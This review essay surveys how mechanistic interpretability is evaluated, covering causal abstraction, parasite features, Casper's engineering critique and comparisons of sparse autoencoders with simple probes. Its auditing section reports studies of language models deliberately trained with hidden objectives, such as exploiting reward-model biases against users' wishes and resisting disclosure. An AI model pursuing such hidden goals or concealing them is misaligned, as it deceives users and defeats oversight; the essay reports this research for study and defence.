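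Zero ablation did slightly worse than chance on the edited Greater-Than circuits. But the behavioural test itself uses resampling, so the mean and zero columns partly measure how much those ablations disagree with resampling. If the task is meant to include information that is the same for every input, zero ablation may be right and resampling wrong.

The resample column is better evidence because both measures use the same kind of replacement there. Between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs from the search methods were misranked, though the average loss was at most 2 points. So a researcher who picks the highest-scoring circuit will often pick the wrong one, but usually one that behaves almost as well. Agreement on answers cannot show whether that circuit also describes the mechanism almost as well.

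Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the signals that the ablation feeds into the circuit. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's own signals on connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, on new prompts as well, and in 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence about the cause but not yet a better test, because the search for signals to restore relied on knowing which circuit was better.

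### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows where in a network a computation happens. The claim that the network follows a particular algorithm is stronger, and the theory of causal abstraction defines what would make it true. For example, one algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and carries one if the ones digits come to ten or more. The carry is an intermediate variable.

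Suppose the base input is 27 + 64 and the source input is 18 + 11. In the base calculation, 7 + 4 = 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. In the source calculation, the carry is 0. If the source's carry replaces the base's, the ones digit is still 1 but the tens digit is only 2 + 6 = 8, so the algorithm gives 81. A network that follows this algorithm should also answer 81 when a researcher patches its internal counterpart of the carry from the source run into the base run. If the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to all such exchanges, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this single framework to describe activation patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and DAS.

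To find the counterpart of the carry, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. DAS allows only rotations of the activation space, but nothing in the definition requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

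- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the inputs from those activations, look up the algorithm's answer after the exchange, and set the network's activations to produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

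The experiments go further than the proof because they drop its last assumption. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible, non-linear alignment map, the models reached an IIA of 100%, so even a network that has learned nothing can get a perfect score.

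Learning such a map is not always easy. In another task, the match to one of three algorithms stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. More importantly, the learned map failed when the IOI test sentences used names absent from training. Linear maps tracked the 410-million-parameter model's abilities much more closely during its training, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this into a principled reason to prefer linear maps.

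*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can match several algorithms at once, so finding one match does not rule out the others. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability.

### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but keep the definition. They compare the result to an old philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object runs any program if the definition is loose enough. In response, they distinguish between an algorithm that a network implements and one that explains the network. Any map that gives the right results under intervention shows how someone could control the network, and they accept this as implementation. But they argue that the map explains little unless it also helps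 to predict what the network will do in new situations.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child succeeds with shapes and faces by judging each pair as "same" or "different" and then comparing the two judgements, the child should also succeed with arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. Similarly, an alignment map should count as explanatory if the same internal variable also takes the right value on unfamiliar inputs. They point to experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would perform well on altered versions of a task. They do not conclude that only linear maps should count, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

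This is a reasonable answer to the IOI result, since the map that matched random networks is the kind that failed on new names. It also means that reporting a high IIA on sentences similar to the training set is not enough, but neither the definition nor the proof specifies how different the test sentences must be.

### Parasite features

Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers adding one neuron to a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that patching from "the woman" into "the man" changes "is" to "are". The test would then support the false claim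 that the model makes verbs plural after female subjects.

A parasite feature is a false match of this kind. It links a direction that separates the inputs to another that steers the output, although the model does not use the first to set the second. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create this link whenever the inputs form two sufficiently distinct clusters along one direction and a large enough push along the other reliably changes the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. Rotations are weaker than other linear maps, which can amplify the difference between the inputs. When the two directions are at right angles, a rotation can turn at most half of that difference into a push on the output.

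The invented verb rule is harmless because nobody would propose it, but a model might well use a carry in addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but rotations had failed to find a carry in it. When Sutter and colleagues allowed a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions, the exchanges began to work. For example, patching the supposed carry changed the answer from 91 to 81.

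Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that was supposed to hold the carry. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The ones digits add up to ten or more in 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so a model that had lost its carry should have made far more mistakes. They note that self-repair could hide some of the damage, so the deletion alone does not prove that the model ignores the subspace. But they also trained maps that used the same difference between inputs to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which a carry would not do.

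In Makelov and colleagues' patching illusion, one direction has no effect on the output and the other is normally inactive. Parasite features don't require either condition. Both directions may be active and useful to the model for other purposes, and the patched activation may occur naturally for different inputs. Removing disconnected parts or looking for unnatural activations may therefore miss parasite features. Sutter and colleagues also found them in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had advised researchers to run DAS. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusion as a special case, but their own definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term they define only informally.

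## Has mechanistic interpretability produced tools that beat simpler methods?

An explanation of a network can be judged on whether it is useful as well as whether it is true. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, questioned the usefulness of interpretability in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS)*, a twelve-part series of posts. In the opening post, *EIS I* (2023), Casper called AI safety an engineering problem at its core and asked why, if researchers hoped interpretability would make highly intelligent systems safe, it had produced so few tools that helped with real systems.

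An engineer would judge a tool successful if it helps someone complete a practical task at least as well as the alternatives do. Casper wanted three kinds of benchmarks, which would test whether a tool helps researchers predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, control the network by editing its parameters, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same job.

Casper thought the best-known mechanistic studies fell short of this standard, partly because of their tasks: detecting curves, continuing repeated sequences, identifying indirect objects and adding numbers in modular arithmetic. None of these seemed important for safety, and the papers did not explain how the tasks were chosen. Trying many tasks and reporting only the one that worked makes a method look better than it is. These tasks also have simple solutions, so a person can guess the algorithm and then look for it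 in the network. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program to solve, and for those problems guessing the algorithm is the hard part.

The circuit proposed for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small explains a much narrower skill than the task's name suggests, and a convenient choice of sentences can hide this. The circuit outputs whichever name has appeared only once. Casper tried a short story in which Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives the skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so the rule gives "Alice", but GPT-2 Small correctly answered "Charlie". The circuit may still be right for the sentences used to find it.

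Casper also doubted that a subnetwork that performs a task must be the mechanism for it. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that deleting weights alone can "train" a network, so searching for a circuit may partly create the circuit it finds. Casper called several of the studies thorough and considered exploratory work necessary, but objected that it made up most of the field.

### The challenge to mechanists

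Casper trained two small networks on secret rules to test the methods on problems their users had not selected. He offered $1,500 in charitable donations, partly funded by Neel Nanda, for recovering the rules and explaining the networks. One network classified images of handwritten digits into two groups with about 96% accuracy. The other, a one-layer transformer, classified pairs of whole numbers with about 97% accuracy.

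Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn fully answered the image problem within months, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. The secret rule compared each image with one particular picture by adding up the differences between their pixels. Images with a small or large total belonged to one class, and those with a medium total to the other. The network had learned detectors for the picture and "anti-detectors" for its opposite, and causal scrubbing supported this account. Casper called the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he had published the picture as a hint, and another contestant found the rule just by experimenting with the model, so it was not a win over simpler methods.

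The labeling rule for the transformer combined curved boundaries with a remainder after division by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network chose its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was infeasible because the network had never learned it. The network had instead learned to label a pair of numbers by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk".

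In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper admitted to having expected the challenges to remain unsolved for longer. But the interpolating network made Casper more pessimistic about the field. If networks often interpolate instead of following a compact program, researchers who look for a program will be disappointed, and even an excellent account of a network's mechanism may teach them little about the subject it was trained on. One toy transformer is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially given Casper's own objection to toy problems.

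### Finding planted triggers

Casper had also helped to build a benchmark closer to a real debugging task. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in an image classifier. Pasting a smiley emoji onto a photograph made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Other triggers changed the whole image's style, for example to elephant skin, or were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced the answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Ordinary test images would not reveal a trojan unless they happened to contain its trigger, but the researchers planted the trojans, so they know the triggers and can check whether a tool helps people find them.

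The first test covered 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. Their task was easier because the images already contained a trigger and the tools only had to mark where it was. Most struggled to do better than a simple program that marks edges.

The team then tested seven methods that construct images from scratch to produce the suspicious answer. People used these images to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With the best method, robust feature-level adversaries, they succeeded 49% of the time. This method searches an image generator for patches that reliably fool the classifier.

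Only two of the seven methods examined the classifier's inner neurons. They doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output, picked the ten that most increased the suspicious answer, and generated images that excited those neurons. This is the kind of feature visualisation used in the Circuits thread. Two more methods applied feature visualisation to the output neuron for the suspicious class, and the other three searched for inputs that change the output. The benchmark therefore tests a technique mechanistic researchers often use, but not circuits or activation patching. A later competition drew four successful entries, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists a refined version of the adversarial method as the new record.

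### Groundwork first

Defenders of the field replied that researchers may need to solve basic problems before they can build useful tools. In a comment on Casper's opening post, Neel Nanda said that understanding superposition is important for anyone who wants "to really grapple with circuits" in language models. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If networks do this, a researcher who studies one neuron at a time will see a mixture of features, and tools built on single neurons will work badly.

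In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that a lack of tools is no cause for alarm if researchers have a clear plan and can say which parts are still missing. He found it more worrying if they only feel that the work must help eventually, because then nobody can tell whether it is on track.

Christopher Potts offers a broader defence in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that "we urgently need scientific theories in AI." Potts compares doing without them to epidemiologists doing without genetics. This is a good reason for somebody to do basic research, but it doesn't show that any particular method is succeeding. Work on superposition did lead to a method that others could test.

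### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by giving each feature its own direction in a dictionary that may hold anywhere from 16,000 to a million entries, called latents. Training typically minimises

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

where λ sets how heavily to penalise each active latent. The result should be a short list of active latents for each input, and the hope is that each latent stands for one recognisable concept. A language model can then write the labels. Training the SAE needs no labelled examples, so it might reveal concepts that researchers had not thought to look for.

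In May 2024 Anthropic published a paper on SAE features from a large language model. Casper had made ten predictions about the paper. In *EIS XIII*, Casper praised its experiments but found that only the three easiest predictions had come true. Anthropic had not compared SAEs with other ways of finding or removing a harmful behaviour. Several groups made such comparisons over the following year.

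Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared SAEs with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to learn accidental patterns in its training data and a few well-chosen SAE latents to generalise better. They tested both on datasets with kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training.

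The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new data, meaning it had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Part of the reason is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations scored about 0.002 lower than the original linear probe on familiar data and 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new data.

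The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data. A latent that seemed to respond to question marks separated harmful from harmless requests suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe, so the experiment somewhat understates what the SAE contributed. "Harmful intent" may also be a mixture of many concepts inside the model rather than one, in which case even a perfect SAE might not have a latent for it.

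Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a similar comparison on 113 datasets, with questions ranging from whether a sentence is grammatical to whether a headline made the front page. They tested whether a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, so that SAE probes could not look better through a lucky choice made after seeing the test results. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement with plentiful data, scarce data or unbalanced classes. Single SAE probes did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

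A good label for a latent can mislead. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs when they used information from the whole text instead of only the last token (a word or part of a word). Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage, but it disappeared when the baseline also used the whole text.

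| What the SAE probe could use | What the baseline could use | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each latent's highest value in the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of the above | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

The paper gives 60 datasets for the whole-text comparison, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the exact rates depend on a small number of wins. The broader pattern recurred throughout the project. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team was "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline. For example, SAE latents helped them find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but ordinary logistic regression found them too.

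Both studies measured how well a method detects a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The team included Geiger and Wu, who helped develop DAS. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently, and the final score was their harmonic mean. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the final score zero, which penalises a model that mentions the bridge constantly but ignores the question.

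Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, followed by finetuning (further training of the model). SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection, and did worse at both than difference-in-means, which uses as its direction the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. The supervised methods had the advantage of learning from 144 examples per concept, while the SAEs relied on labels that a language model had written for their latents. However, the concepts came from the SAEs' own lists of labels.

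In reply, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) suggests that poor labels were much of the problem. It used supervision to choose and label the latents, and SAEs then came close to the performance of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters. This improvement shows that the SAEs contained more useful directions than AxBench had found. But finetuning had ranked below prompting in AxBench, and an SAE that needs labelled examples loses part of its advantage over supervised methods.

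Better reconstruction is not a reliable sign of progress either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Recovery may be easier or harder in real networks, where researchers have no list of true features to check against.

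The methods that lost in these comparisons were the more elaborate ones, which try to break activations down into concepts before using them. Linear probes and difference-in-means also read internal activations, and they did very well at detection, so these results do not show that looking inside a network is useless. Smith and colleagues thought linear probes could already monitor for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

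### Audits of hidden objectives

SAEs might do better than probes when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it detects. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this with a blind game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models favour, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, and it exploited the other five as well.

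Three of four teams discovered the objective. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, two teams had SAEs and quickly found latents related to the biases. This is one of the best practical results for SAEs, since the investigators did not know the answer and the task resembles one that safety researchers want to do. But at least one of the three successful teams did not use SAEs. Nanda called auditing games one of the best tests so far of how useful different techniques are.

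AuditBench, a later benchmark from Anthropic, contains 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigates them with 13 sets of tools. Black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, were the most effective overall when another model generated varied prompts. Interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets, such as models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. On models trained more strongly against disclosure, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the agent do worse.

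The agent may be partly to blame, since a tool could bring up accurate evidence that the agent ignored or failed to separate from irrelevant results. A more skilled investigator might get more out of the same tools. With this agent, though, black-box methods did at least as well.

Other successes are narrower. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that ablating SAE latents worked better than the alternatives for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data was scarce. Casper's own example of interpretability that had just become useful engineering was a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled human players. Watching the program play would be a hard way to get the same result, but improving chess is some way from making an AI system safe.

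### The pragmatic turn

After its negative results, Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research lower priority and turned to other projects, including comparisons of models before and after training and studies of models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained failures. They based their decision on more than one experiment, reasoning that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

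Nanda, who runs the team and helped write both probing studies, gave a similar account in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He described this as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

This view is now known as pragmatic interpretability. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* contrasts it with ambitious interpretability, which Leo Gao has defended. Pragmatic researchers start from a safety task on which they can measure progress, while those in the ambitious camp try to understand a network completely from the bottom up. Pragmatic researchers largely accept Casper's standard. The word "mechanistic" also matters less to them, because they count a linear probe that catches harmful requests as a success even if nobody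 knows how the model produces the signal.

Some researchers do not accept that standard. Geiger, in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, says that prediction and control are "not really what I would consider the core idea" of mechanistic interpretability, and emphasises basic science instead. Researchers who take this position do not need to beat prompting at steering, but they need good evidence that their explanations are true, so the problems with patching, ablation and alignment maps matter even more to them.

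### What evaluation proposals require

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats both validating explanations and applying them to practical goals as unsolved problems. The review's many co-authors, including Casper and Nanda, come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Isabelle Lee et al., 2026) is more specific about validation, arguing that an interpretability method should produce claims that others can reproduce, that experiments could disprove, and that predict something new.

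In a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take up both demands and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They propose a common framework that judges mechanistic claims on five dimensions and combines the results in a single protocol, so that a good score on one measure cannot substitute for the others. They list false confidence from a partial or incorrect explanation among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and they leave open when mechanistic understanding is necessary. It is too early to know whether researchers will adopt the framework.

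The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) already puts part of this into practice by testing different methods on the same four tasks. Two of them, IOI and arithmetic, were chosen because researchers had studied them extensively. It also includes multiple-choice questions and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of science questions, because these had not been studied as much, which goes some way towards meeting Casper's complaint about convenient tasks. One part of the benchmark tests how well methods locate the variables of a hypothesised algorithm inside a model. Supervised methods did best, while SAE latents were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation.

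The benchmark's developers take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. But the benchmark scores how well a method locates circuits and variables, so it relies on the kind of faithfulness and intervention tests that a wrong explanation can pass. It also doesn't measure whether the result helps anyone find or fix a fault. Measuring that requires tests such as AuditBench, where the comparison includes people or agents who have only a prompt to work with.
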